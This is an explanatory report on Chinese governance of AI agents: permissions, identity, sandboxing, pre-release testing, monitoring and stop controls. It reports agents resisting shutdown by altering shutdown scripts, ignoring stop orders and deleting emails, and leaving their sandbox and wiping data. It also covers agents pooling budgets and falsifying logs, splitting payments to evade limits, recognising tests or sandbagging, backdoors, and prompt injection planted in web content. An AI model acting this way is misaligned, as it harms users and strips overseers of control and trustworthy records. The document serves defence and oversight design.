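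The "final say" is harder to apply to decisions that the agent makes alone. The user usually learns of such a decision afterwards, so having the final say amounts to being able to reverse it. That works for a calendar entry, but it helps little with a non-refundable ticket or a deleted file with no backup. A sensible reading of point 6 would therefore exclude irreversible actions from the decisions an agent may make alone, although the agencies do not draw the line there.

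The user's consent may also not be enough. Bamboo Works' *AI Agent regulation* reports that a court suggested an agent working on another company's platform could need the platform's permission as well as the user's, a principle it calls "dual authorization". Huxiu expects agents to need more than two permissions, because the airline, the payment company, the bank and the phone's operating system each control something the agent needs. These requirements protect the companies that impose them, but a platform could also use them to block every agent except its own and cite security as the reason.

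### Identity and registration

Deciding whether to admit an agent requires knowing which agent it is and for whom it acts. Point 4 of the Opinions proposes exploring registration platforms that would manage agents' digital identities, help people and other agents find them, and record each agent's declared capabilities. Users could also look up an agent's developer, deployment method, interface protocols and compliance certificates.

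The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the country's domain name registry, opened a first platform of this kind in September. Huxiu reports that the platform, ATI, reuses DNS, which connects names such as a website's to machines, and the certificate system that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. ATI ties an agent's identity to these systems. Another system can verify the agent's certificate before connecting, and a transparent log helps outsiders notice a false entry. CNNIC does not approve the agent's individual actions.

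Private companies are also working on identity. Ant Group's technology arm has announced blockchain-based identity cards for agents, according to DoNews. An agent's identity is of little use if only the company that issued it recognises it, since a booking agent has to deal with airlines, hotels and banks. People's Daily Online's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) reports that in November CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba, Douyin and 14 other bodies launched a self-regulation convention that covers a trust system and shared infrastructure for connecting agents.

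Identity also matters for liability. Yu Rui, a researcher at the First Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, told the China computer conference in October 2026 that agents need identities that others can recognise, verify and trace. According to China Youth Daily's *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026), Yu's reason was that an agent cannot bear legal responsibility. That responsibility falls on the people, organisations and platforms behind it, and a victim has to be able to find them.

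Verifying an agent's identity protects against impersonation, one of the risks TC260 lists in clause 2.2.1(a). It does not help when an attacker hijacks a genuine agent, because that agent still presents a valid certificate. It also does not determine what the agent may do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised there. Security teams also have to check on whose behalf the agent acts and whether its task stays within bounds.

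### Permissions that expire

The usual rule for these bounds is least privilege, which gives an agent only the rights its current task requires. The Xinhua and CAICT guide recommends least-privilege boundaries wherever an assistant calls a tool.

Time limits are part of the same idea. Huxiu compares a permission to a lease, which has a scope, conditions and an end date. A person may keep the same agent for years, so its identity should last, but its right to spend money should end when the task is done. Otherwise the agent accumulates access that nobody remembers granting, and anyone who steals its credentials gets all of it.

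Because trained safeguards are only soft constraints, Huxiu recommends enforcing the limits through a separate control layer between the agent and its tools. The agent only submits a request, such as "pay this order". The control layer checks the agent's identity, its permission and the risk of the action, then allows the request, refuses it, delays it, refers it to a person or runs it in a sandbox.

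Alibaba Cloud sells a product along these lines. A gateway intercepts each call that an agent makes to an outside service through MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools, and evaluates who is acting, what the action is, which resource it affects and in what context. Huxiu illustrates the kind of rules such a layer could apply:

- A payment above 50,000 yuan goes to a person for approval.
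- The deletion of more than 100 files waits five minutes while an administrator receives a warning.
- A request to reach a website outside an approved list fails.
- A request also fails if the agent's identity does not match the identity on its credential.

These rules are crude, which is an advantage because a program can apply them without interpreting anything. Persuasive text on a web page cannot make the program treat 60,000 as less than 50,000. The protection depends on keeping the control layer inaccessible to the agent. An agent with administrator rights on the machine that runs the gateway could change the rules.

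The agencies' own text is less specific. In points 7 and 8 of the Opinions, they call for built-in rules, behavioural guardrails and research on permission management, and they suggest using blockchain to make agents' behaviour traceable in key settings. Industry began work on detailed requirements earlier, and the China Software Industry Association issued a standard on agents' actions, *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025), seven months before the Opinions.

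### Inputs, plans, tools and memory

An agent can misuse even a narrow permission if somebody has tampered with its instructions, tools or memory. The Xinhua and CAICT guide, which came out three months before Framework 3.0, divides an assistant's work into input, perception, decision, memory, tools, execution and cooperation, much as the framework does. It shows what a group of Chinese institutions already considered good practice, but its requirements are not TC260's.

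At the input stage, the guide requires defences against planted instructions and manipulated images or other media. These defences cannot be perfect, because an assistant has to read web pages and emails to be useful, and the same text may contain both the information it needs and an attack.

Planning is the least developed part. Xinhua's account gives concrete requirements for input, memory, tools, execution and cooperation, but none for decision, probably because a bad plan is harder to recognise than a bad payment. Each step may look reasonable, and the fault may appear only when someone compares the whole plan with what the user wanted. Separating the request from its execution helps because a person or program can inspect the plan before the agent carries it out.

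The guide requires tool calls to pass through a gateway. In point 9 of the Opinions, which covers supply-chain security, the agencies ask for closer management of model access, interface calls and extension tools, and for a way to share warnings. In clause 2.1.4(b), a part of the risk chapter that is not specifically about agents, TC260 warns that the skills, plug-ins and service interfaces an agent calls may contain defects, backdoors or faulty settings. An agent that may install its own add-ons can therefore gain abilities and weaknesses that nobody approved. Treating each installation as a request for a new permission would prevent this.

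Memory needs protection because a change there can influence every later task. TC260's clause on poisoned data covers tampering with an agent's memory, as well as with knowledge bases, document stores and web sources. The guide prescribes isolation between sessions to stop information from one conversation surfacing in another, encryption to protect the store against theft, and tamper protection to guard against outside changes. None of these measures stops the agent from saving a falsehood itself. If text on a travel site leads a booking agent to remember that its user always prefers that site, the agent saves the entry in the normal way, and it looks like any other. The agent would have to record where each memory came from, so that it never treats a claim from a web page as the user's preference.

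The guide is also partly promotional. It recommends connecting assistants to an authoritative knowledge base, and Xinhua presents its own news archive as a suitable one. This is a reason to be careful with the guide's claim that such a source would improve safety, but it does not weaken the requirements on permissions and memory.

### An illustration: a flight for 5,000 yuan

Suppose on Monday a user tells an AI travel agent on a phone to book a flight to Shanghai for the following week, for at most 5,000 yuan. Huxiu shows how software might record this as a delegation. The record names the user and the agent, gives the task and the budget, allows payment, forbids contracts and expires on Friday. It permits two further delegations, and the user can revoke it at any time. The table divides such a task into permissions and assigns each step to a class of decision from the Opinions. The table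 is an illustration, not an official template.

| Step | Permission | When it ends | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a date | Read next week's calendar entries | Once the agent has picked a date | Agent alone |
| Compare flights | Search approved travel sites | At booking, or on Friday | Agent alone |
| Enter the traveller's details | Send one identity number to the chosen seller | Once the seller accepts the order | Agent, as authorised on Monday |
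| Pay | Make one payment of up to 5,000 yuan to that seller | After the payment, or on Friday | User confirms the flight, date and total |
| Record the trip | Add one calendar entry | Once the entry is saved | Agent alone |
| Exceed the limit, rebook or sign a contract | None | Does not apply | User alone |

The agent interrupts the user only for the payment. By then it has settled the details, so the user can check the date and price together before a mistake costs any money. The agent needs a new instruction to rebook because its permission to pay has ended. This is inconvenient if the airline cancels the flight at midnight, and some users would accept a broader permission to avoid it.

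The travel agent may pass part of the work to a flight agent, which may use a payment agent. Huxiu's rule for such chains is that a sub-agent's authority must be a subset of its parent's:

Authority(child) ⊆ Authority(parent)

The flight agent might get the date, the traveller's identity number and the price limit, but not the calendar. If it finds a ticket for 4,600 yuan, the payment agent needs only the right to pay that sum once to that airline. The payment agent cannot add a hotel or a hire car, because no agent above it in the chain was authorised to buy one. It also cannot delegate further, because the chain has used up its two delegations. Huxiu mentions draft proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, for authorisation tokens whose permissions can be narrowed in this way at every transfer.

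The subset rule does not stop sub-agents from jointly exceeding their parent's limit. If the travel agent gives two sub-agents 5,000 yuan each, both stay within its limit, but together they could spend 10,000. An agent could also get around the limit by splitting one expensive ticket into two payments. To prevent this, the control layer has to keep a running total for the whole task and check every payment against what is left. JD.com's protocol uses a separate account for agent payments, which could be a simpler safeguard. If the account holds only 5,000 yuan and has no credit, the agents cannot spend more than that, however they divide the payments.

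### Where the limits fail

Huxiu's example depends on someone turning a sentence into exact permissions. Wei Tao, chief technology security officer at Ant Group, told the October conference that agents work mainly through natural language, which is ambiguous and makes it hard to define where control begins and ends. "At most 5,000 yuan" could mean the fare alone or the fare with taxes and luggage, one way or return. In Huxiu's example, the user sets a budget of 5,000 yuan, but the software record requires a price below 5,000, so a strict check would reject a ticket at exactly that price. This error is harmless, but a similar one in an instruction about which files to delete might cause damage.

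If the agent translates the instruction into permissions itself, a hijacked agent could also grant itself broad permissions. According to China Youth Daily, Wei called agents clever but naive and easily misled, and warned that an attacker could use the knowledge bases, databases and tools behind them as stepping stones. If users saw the final permissions before the task began, they would catch some of these errors.

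That means one more screen to approve, and Huxiu warns that a system which asks for permission at every step will train its users to click "allow" without thinking. The confirmation then protects the company, which can point to the user's consent, more than it protects the user. Asking less often leaves more decisions to the agent. Under Huxiu's threshold of 50,000 yuan, nobody would review a flight payment, while the guide's rule for financial services would require a review of even the smallest transfer. Spending caps and reversible actions reduce the number of prompts while still protecting the user, so they are probably a better first resort than adding prompts.

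An agent can also do damage without exceeding its permissions. The booking agent may buy a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day at 4,900 yuan, and if the user confirms out of habit, the purchase will pass every check. Permissions that are safe separately may also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read private documents and send messages can leak those documents. Least privilege lowers this risk by keeping the set of permissions small, but restricting an agent until it can do no harm would also prevent it from doing much useful work.

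Geopolitechs reported in May that many Chinese experts considered American fears about runaway agents overstated, because people can always impose hard limits through computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms. The Hugging Face break-in two months later weakened that argument, because agents that had nearly used up their individual computing budgets spent the remainder helping the others. Quotas for individual agents must be combined with limits on what agents may do together. The Xinhua and CAICT guide calls for identity checks between cooperating agents and monitoring of group behaviour.

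At the October conference, Ren Kui of Zhejiang University said that agents were moving from single replies to long tasks and continuous operation, and that they had security problems in identity, planning, memory and tools. Xiao Yajun, deputy head of Huawei's cybersecurity and privacy department, thought agents might form an unprecedented "super-complex system" and said the greatest challenge at present was keeping them within set boundaries. Hu Xia of Shanghai AI Lab compared technical protection to a seat belt and stressed that users' own safety awareness matters just as much.

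One speaker proposed that an AI system should not be allowed to rewrite its ultimate goal, approve its own evolution, acquire more resources or widen its own permissions, though it could still plan, improve itself, use resources and call tools. The limits on resources and permissions are the easiest to enforce, because a program outside the model can control access to both. Such a program can't detect a rewritten goal in the same way. The agents at Hugging Face caused harm without needing a new goal, and would have broken the limits on resources and permissions while complying with the one on goals.

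Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, described a case from Xu's own group in which a student asked an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside a sandbox. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data. China Youth Daily takes this as evidence that agents can break through isolation. Xu's account also fits a simpler explanation, that the student told the agent to work in a sandbox but left it with access to the whole computer.

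## Isolation and testing before release

Somebody has to build an agent's isolation and check that it holds before the agent starts work, as the student's wiped computer illustrates. A technical sandbox, unlike a regulatory one, can provide that isolation.

### A barrier and a supervised trial

A technical sandbox protects everyone outside it from the agent being tested. The tester runs the agent on a separate or virtual machine, blocks its route to outside networks and gives it copied files and dummy passwords. In Box 2, TC260 lists weak isolation among the conditions that let an agent's faulty reasoning lead to a real operation.

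A sandbox can also fail in parts that the tester did not build. TC260 warns in clause 2.1.4(a) that security problems can spread between pools of computing power, and that scheduling platforms may have flaws. Test agents often run on shared machines in a data centre, so the software that divides those machines is part of the sandbox. The tester should therefore test the sandbox first, for example by trying to reach an outside website from inside it. This would probably have revealed the open connection in the Kimi K3 test.

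In principle 1.1, TC260 calls for the active use of "sandbox" supervision and similar mechanisms, to give new technologies room to make errors and correct them. Chapter 4.3 covers regulatory sandboxes, and its heading describes them as flexible, dynamic and controllable. A regulatory sandbox protects a company from punishment for honest mistakes during a trial. It also gives the public some protection, because the regulator is watching and the trial is usually small.

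The maker of a flight-booking agent could use both a technical and a regulatory sandbox. In the technical sandbox, the agent would book from a simulated airline with fake money. Nobody could lose anything, but the maker would learn little about how real customers phrase their requests. In the regulatory sandbox, a few hundred customers in one city might use the agent to buy real tickets. The regulator might treat the first wrong bookings as faults to fix, giving the company legal leeway that technical barriers could not. The company would still need those barriers to help stop the agent from sending a customer's identity number to a stranger.

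In Principle 1.1, TC260 also limits the tolerance to mechanisms with controllable risk, and wants prompt action against dangers to the public's legal rights, the public interest, national security or human survival. A company that can't contain its agent in a closed test would have a weak case for a trial with real customers, so the technical sandbox should come first.

### Testing the model and testing the agent

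One company often makes the model and another builds an agent by connecting it to tools, accounts and memory. In principle 1.3, TC260 calls for a clear division of safety responsibilities among model developers, service providers and users, and the later chapters follow a similar division.

| | Model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Technical countermeasures | Chapter 3.1, on inherent risks | Chapter 3.2, on application risks |
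| Guidelines | Chapter 5.1, for research and development | Chapter 5.2, for building and deployment |
| What a test can examine | Deception, hidden abilities, refusal to shut down | Tools, permissions, connections, memory |
| Who can repair a fault | The developer, by further training | The builder, by changing tools or access |

TC260 classifies rule-breaking, deception and the evasion of safeguards as inherent risks of the model, so the matching countermeasures are in chapter 3.1. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model usually can't train these behaviours out of it, but it can keep the agent from accessing anything valuable or refuse to use the model.

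The builder can't rely on the developer's test results either. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat window may behave differently when it has a payment tool and a long task. According to Huxiu, the framework treats deployment as a separate stage in the agent life cycle. At that stage, somebody replaces the dummy accounts with real ones. A careful builder would repeat the tests after connecting each new account or tool, since each one gives the agent new abilities.

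TC260 had already published separate guidance for this stage. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes a document dated 1 July 2026 that is meant to help individuals and organisations assess, deploy, operate and decommission agents securely. The guidance is tied to China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Including individuals is sensible because a person who installs an agent on a home computer also makes deployment decisions, usually without access to a test laboratory.

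Testing before release matters even more for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't repair every copy. A test with the safeguards in place covers only some of the versions that people will run, so the developer would also have to test what the model can do without safeguards. In the interview excerpted by China Daily, Wen Yuheng said that Framework 3.0 calls for stronger safety management of the open-source ecosystem and the supply chain.

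### What a test could look like

The flight-booking agent, with its limit of 5,000 yuan, can serve as an illustration. These test cases are not TC260's. They cover the three ways in which an agent can go wrong:

- **Hijacking.** The tester hides an instruction in a hotel review, asking for the traveller's identity number. The agent fails if it sends the number to anyone except the chosen seller.
- **Misunderstanding.** The user asks for a flight "next Friday", which could mean either of two dates. The agent fails if it pays without checking which one the user meant.
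- **Rule-breaking.** The cheapest ticket costs 5,400 yuan, but the payment tool accepts several smaller payments. The agent fails if it splits the price instead of reporting that it found nothing within the limit.

The tester has to examine the record of the agent's actions, because the agent can report "Your flight is booked" whether it made the purchase honestly or split the payment. The agent must also be unable to alter the record, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified theirs.

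One successful run is weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because a model can respond differently to the same task. As a statistical rule of thumb, if an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as one in 100. A company would need about 300,000 clean runs to rule out a rate of one failure in 100,000 tasks, as in Li Zhongrui's example. Even then, the result would apply only to tasks like those in the test.

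Simulation makes it practical to run many tests, but some failures occur only in combinations of conditions that nobody thought to simulate. TC260 acknowledges part of this problem in clause 2.1.2(c), where it warns that complex or changing surroundings can cause an algorithm to perform worse and make wrong decisions.

### What changed after version 2.0

Geopolitechs lists the evolution of large models into agents among the developments that prompted version 2.0, along with small open-source models that were easier to use. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European standards project, that version kept the technical measures and safety guidelines of version 1.0 and added detail to them.

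Version 2.0 already covered the full life cycle, so testing throughout it was not new in 2026. The main addition for builders is the appendix on agents. TC260 also had new evidence about testing from the Hugging Face incident, which came ten months after version 2.0.

Officials describe the other changes in general terms. CNR reports that the new version puts more weight on measures that companies can carry out and promotes capacity for safety testing and assessment, content identification and traceability. This suggests more attention to testing but doesn't establish that any particular test became stricter.

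### Who does the testing

The system combines self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties, and reviews and spot checks by regulators, according to Li Yangchun, a deputy institute head at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies. In a September report by the state broadcaster CCTV, republished by CNR, Li said that testers should adjust the content, scope and scenarios of their tests as the technology changes. Li also said that assessments at set stages and emergency tests should continue throughout the process.

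The company knows its product best and can test it at any time, but it also wants to sell the product. Wen Yuheng told CCTV in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* that companies which follow the framework voluntarily will gain credibility with users. That credibility is an incentive to test, but it also rewards companies that choose easy tests and advertise the results.

A third party can correct for this bias if it is free to choose the tests and report a failure. Reuters reported in The Straits Times that Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments. They also envisage evaluation bodies and security researchers testing and auditing open models. An assessor hired by the developer has some reason to please it. Researchers who download an open model need no contract with the developer, but they can start only after release. Anthropic advocates placing independent monitors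 inside AI companies, which China has not proposed.

Regulators have the authority to demand access but can check only a fraction of products. If they treat a phone agent that books flights as an everyday product under the May 2026 Opinions, it might reach millions of people without an outside test.

Wang Zhiwei admitted that China lacks routine professional testing of safety guardrails. Without such tests, third parties have no regular way to verify a company's claims, and inspectors have little to compare them with. The admission is more credible because Wang's employer helped draft the framework, and an official has no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in the official system. Wang also said that rules and technical tools are weak where AI risks overlap with data security and personal information. A booking agent that leaks an identity number is an example of this overlap.

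The Chinese state research institute CAICT describes similar difficulties in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). It says that AI safety is harder to test and evaluate than traditional network and data security, and that defences are still at an exploratory stage. CAICT has also published the full results of its own security evaluation of coding models for the first time, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

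Outside testers also need to know what has gone wrong elsewhere. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance said in the CCTV report that industry bodies could collect cases, pass on incident notices and develop shared standards. If companies reported failures honestly, others could turn a break-out at one company into a test case within days.

### No common pass mark

TC260 sets no numerical pass mark, standard test suite or capability threshold in its principles or its risk chapter, and the officials who explained the framework in September mentioned none. A capability threshold is a level of ability, for instance in hacking, at which a developer must add protection or delay release. Without these, two companies can both say they tested their agents even if one used much harder tests.

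Several Chinese organisations are working on measures that could fill part of the gap. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts in July to build a safety benchmark. The centre said current frameworks do not meet the needs of safety governance. Its benchmark is to combine stress tests, human oversight and automated fuzzing (feeding a system large amounts of unusual input to see whether it fails).

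The plan covers content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Most of these concern what a model writes, and Chen mentions no separate dimension for what an agent does with its tools. A model could give polite, accurate and fair answers and still split a payment. Companies that help build the benchmark may also learn enough to train their models for it, unless the centre keeps some of the tests secret.

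*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the state telecoms company China Mobile, is better suited to agents. It proposes 55 metrics in four dimensions and combines static evaluation, which examines a system without running it, with dynamic evaluation of the running agent and tests in which attackers face defenders. It is an informational draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, so it has no binding force, and it expires in January 2027.

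Concordia AI already publishes independent results. Its *AI Safety in China* reported in a May 2026 headline that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, after Concordia AI launched a new version of its monitoring platform, another headline reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI set this threshold itself, and developers are not obliged to act when a model crosses it.

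| Project | What it tests | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry centre, described by Chen | Generative AI, with 31 specific risks | Under construction since July 2026 |
| China Mobile proposal by Han and colleagues | Agents, with 55 metrics | Draft, expires January 2027 |
| Monitoring platform of Concordia AI | Risks of frontier models | Version 2.0 launched in July 2026 |

Pass marks should differ between agents, because a failure rate that users accept in a calendar assistant would be intolerable in an agent that controls a power station. Setting marks by risk grade would fit TC260's own approach better than using a single mark. Each grade would also need separate marks for different types of failure, since an average score could hide a rare but disastrous one.

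### When a model recognises the test

Even a demanding pass mark would be of limited use if a model behaved differently in tests than in real use, and TC260 acknowledges in Box 1 that some models have done so. Researchers call a model's ability to notice that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

A model may notice unintended signs that it is being tested, such as a mailbox with only ten messages, a bank with one customer, or access to only a short list of websites. Many of these signs result from the isolation itself. Connecting the agent to real services would make the test more convincing, but it would also expose those services to the agent. Testers can reduce this conflict by using detailed imitations of real services, although these are expensive and never complete.

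A little arithmetic shows how much awareness can distort a result. Let r be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. Let p be its rate of misconduct when it believes the situation is real, and q its rate when it knows that it is in a test. The tester then measures:

measured rate = (1 − r) × p + r × q

Suppose the model recognises nine tests out of ten and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 5 per cent of the time in the rest. The tester measures a rate of 0.5 per cent, or one failure in 200 runs, while users may experience one in 20. If the model recognised every test, the tester would measure zero. More runs of the same test would only make the misleading figure more precise.

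A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, published harmful software after it took its surroundings for a simulation. In such a case q is higher than p. A tester who knows only that the model recognised the test can't tell whether the result overstates or understates the danger.

TC260 wants to grade risk partly by a system's level of intelligence, which has to be measured. A model that conceals its ability by deliberately performing badly on tests could be graded too low and therefore be subject to weaker controls. A capability threshold would have the same weakness.

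Backdoors have a similar effect but don't require any awareness from the model. TC260 warns in clause 2.1.1(c) that attackers may plant one in a model. A backdoor can stay inactive until a particular phrase or date triggers it, so the model can pass any test that lacks the trigger. The routine tests that Wang Zhiwei found missing include tests for backdoors in open-source components.

Li Yangchun has called for tests that change with the technology and resemble real settings, which is the closest thing to an official answer to the problem of models recognizing tests. Changing the scenarios makes it harder for a developer to train a model for a known test, and realistic settings remove some of the signs that a model is being tested. Neither guarantees that the model will mistake the test for real use, and more capable models may well notice subtler signs.

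Evaluators can also give a model the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without, and compare its behaviour. A large difference is a warning, but the comparison will show no difference if the model detects signs of a test both times. Evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

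Spot checks could be particularly useful if inspectors used ordinary customer accounts, because the agent would then encounter the same conditions as in normal service. However, the inspectors would be dealing with real airlines and real money, so they could not safely try the most dangerous cases. A regulatory sandbox has a similar limit, although its trials with real customers also leave fewer signs of a test. The most dangerous behaviour would still have to be tested behind a technical barrier, where a capable model is most likely to detect the test.

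## Monitoring, interruption and human takeover

A capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test, so a company also needs controls that work while an agent is serving real customers. Software first records the agent's actions, then detects a departure from the task, warns somebody and blocks the next action. A person then takes over and restores the earlier state.

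Principle 1.5 of TC260's framework lists technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response but doesn't divide them into steps. The May 2026 Opinions, issued by three agencies, are more specific, although their requests are spread over several points.

| Step | Framework 3.0 | May 2026 Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Traceability, according to CNR | Point 7: verifiable and traceable behaviour in key settings |
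| Detect | Principle 1.5: technical monitoring | Points 2 and 10: tools to detect abnormal behaviour, regular risk identification |
| Warn | Principle 1.5: early warning | Point 10: early warning |
| Block | Principle 1.5: emergency response | Points 2 and 10: interception and blocking |
| Hand over | Principle 1.5: AI always under human control | Point 6: the user's final say; point 10: joint review by people and machines |
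| Restore | Principle 1.5: emergency response | Point 2: recovery |

The Straits Times reported that the Opinions "require developers" to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The Geopolitechs translation has weaker wording. The agencies mention these four abilities in a point about tools for building agents, where they call for better security tools but don't name any company that must have them. This is a goal for the industry that a regulator could hardly enforce against a single developer.

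TC260 also has guidelines for operators (chapter 5.3) and users (chapter 5.4) while an application is running. The user guidelines take up about four pages of the Chinese text, twice as many as the operator guidelines. According to CNR, the framework aims for companies to have internal management and emergency procedures that let them discover, locate and deal with problems.

### Recording and detecting

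In clause 2.1.2(a), TC260 warns that the opaque reasoning of deep-learning systems makes errors hard to correct quickly or trace to anyone responsible. A log of the agent's actions solves part of this problem. It can show which web page a booking agent read just before choosing a flight and which account paid, but not why the agent chose that flight. Tencent vice-president Zhu Dianjun told Science and Technology Daily in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) that the company's agents belong to the same system of accounts and permissions as other users, and that every data access, tool call and task leaves a trace.

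A program outside the agent should write the log so that the agent cannot falsify it. The blockchain that the agencies suggest in point 7 would reveal later changes to an entry, but not whether the entry was false when it was written.

People can also use the log to check an agent's output. According to Huxiu, the framework places this check just before retirement in the agent's life cycle. For the booking agent, someone would have to compare its final message with the airline's and the bank's records.

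It is easy to detect an action that breaks a fixed rule, such as a price limit, but harder to detect a series of permitted steps that are wrong only in combination. IT168's *智能体进了业务，安全如何跟上？* (2026) describes a product from the Beijing company Jingxin Wanwei that applies three checks in order. Fixed rules catch known dangers, then a semantic check looks for suspicious meaning, and finally a large model judges the remaining cases. This order keeps costs down because few actions reach the large model. However, text planted to mislead the agent might also mislead the model that judges it. The company says its system more than triples audit efficiency, but that is a vendor's figure.

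The company also sells a way to find unregistered agents, which a security team cannot monitor if it does not know they exist. IT168 cites research by the magazine *Caijing*, which found that employees were building their own agents with AI coding tools and that one large manufacturer developed 13,000 agents in the first quarter of 2026.

Some failures are too small to trigger an alarm. At a Shanghai forum covered in Southern Metropolis Daily's *如何管行为、管关系？* (2026), Wei Tao of Ant Group warned that an agent which gets only 2 per cent of its decisions wrong can do lasting damage as the errors accumulate. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a task with 50 decisions is

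1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64 per cent

A monitor that examines each action separately may miss most slightly wrong decisions, because they look much like right ones. The operator would also have to check a sample of finished tasks against what the users wanted.

### Agents faster than their supervisors

At the same forum, Zhou Zhifeng, a senior vice-president of Ant Group, described a company with 30,000 employees and 100,000 active agents. If each agent did 100 tasks a day, as in Li Zhongrui's example, and one task in 100,000 went wrong, there would be 100 failures a day among ten million tasks. A monitor that caught them all but also wrongly flagged one normal task in 1,000 would produce about 10,100 warnings a day, of which only about one in 100 would be real. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 105 people working full-time, and they would soon expect every warning to be false.

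People are also slow compared with AI. Ren Kui of Zhejiang University told the forum that AI can go from finding a weakness to completing an attack in as little as 27 seconds, and concluded that defences which rely on people to handle alarms cannot last. The legal commentator Zhao Jingwu similarly writes in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026) that agents scan for weaknesses and try passwords without tiring, while defenders still depend on human labour. Ren's figure is for the fastest attacks, not typical ones. Both were discussing attacks on a company's systems, but a company's own agent works just as fast when it goes wrong.

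The damage depends roughly on three quantities:

damage ≈ speed of the agent × (time to detect + time to stop)

If an agent deletes 20 files a second, and the monitor takes ten seconds to detect this and a person takes another 80 to stop it, the agent will delete 1,800 files. Better training might shorten the person's response by a few seconds, while automatic blocking removes nearly all of the 80-second delay. A speed limit on the agent reduces the damage even if detection and response are slow. Huxiu's rule that a deletion of more than 100 files must wait five minutes is one such limit.

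The program should block dangerous actions first and warn afterwards, leaving a person to decide whether the agent may continue. In Economic Daily's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026), Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argued for early warning before an incident and blocking during it, instead of repairs afterwards. Wu said that security teams had long responded to problems wherever they arose, and would always be slightly too late against swarms of agents.

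Chinese companies that signed the self-regulation convention launched by 20 organisations in November have similarly promised to improve run-time monitoring, control of behaviour and circuit breakers. A circuit breaker is a program that cuts an agent off when a measured value passes a limit, for instance ten payments in a minute. It will sometimes stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong. This is acceptable when the agent is about to transfer money but a nuisance when it is sorting photographs, so the limits should depend on the possible harm.

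### A stop control the agent cannot reach

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to check an email inbox and do nothing without approval. According to IT168, which relies on press reports, the agent began deleting emails in bulk and ignored repeated orders to stop. Yue had to run to the computer and end the process by hand.

The manual stop worked where the orders failed because ending the process removes the program's means to act, regardless of how the model responds to an order. An order to stop is only more text input, which the model may misread or disregard.

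A shutdown script falls between the two. It doesn't need the model's cooperation, but it is a file, and an agent with permission to change files may be able to change it. Models in Box 1 altered or disabled such scripts. OpenClaw would be hard to contain this way because it has system-level permissions and can run commands and access files, according to a safety guide for such agents from AIIA (2026), a Chinese industry alliance.

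A reliable stop control must use an account that the agent cannot access. From that account, an operator can end the agent's process, close its network connection or cancel its credentials. For example, if an agent makes bookings on a phone, the bank could let the customer freeze the agent's payment account.

In Box 1, TC260 calls the models' behaviour a new challenge to "interruptibility" but does not specify where a stop control should be. In the Opinions, the agencies ask for interception and blocking but do not specify a location either. Huxiu explicitly says that the layer that allows or refuses actions should be independent of the model. TC260's own examples imply that a stop control should be out of the agent's reach, but a company could put one within reach without contradicting the wording of Box 1 or principle 1.5.

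Even an external control can fail. If an agent has obtained credentials that nobody knows about, or has copied its program to another machine, cancelling the known credentials will not stop it. The stop control also needs protection from human attackers, who could use it to shut down all of a hospital's agents at once.

Huxiu recommends stopping a single capability rather than the whole agent where possible. For example, the operator would freeze payments if they go wrong, or block a tool that an attacker has poisoned. People will probably intervene sooner if doing so is less disruptive. But this works only if somebody knows which part is at fault. When an agent behaves strangely for no known reason, stopping all of it is safer.

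### Taking over and undoing the damage

A person who takes over needs to know what state the task is in. Participants at the Shanghai forum wanted companies to be able to see what an agent intends to do, what it has done and what it has achieved. They also insisted that people be able to intervene in services that matter to the public and in critical business, where there is little room for error. Suppose a circuit breaker stops the booking agent after it has ordered a ticket but before it has paid, and the airline is holding the seat until six o'clock. A user who doesn't know this may lose the seat or order a second ticket.

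Somebody must also be available to take over. A vice-president for cybersecurity at Siemens told Science and Technology Daily that it should be clear who is responsible and how to escalate a problem, and that the degree of human supervision should vary with the level of risk. The user is the obvious person to take over from the booking agent, but an agent that runs a company's servers at night would need an engineer on duty with the authority to stop it.

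Restoring the earlier state means something different for each kind of action:

- **Files and databases.** The operator can restore a copy, provided the agent could not delete that too. The agent that erased PocketOS's database also erased its backups.
- **Payments and bookings.** A refund is a new transaction, and the airline or the payee may refuse it.
- **Messages and leaked data.** The sender can apologise or correct a message, but cannot make the recipient forget an identity number.
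- **The agent's memory.** If a false entry caused the mistake, the operator has to remove it as well, or the agent may make the same mistake again after the restart.

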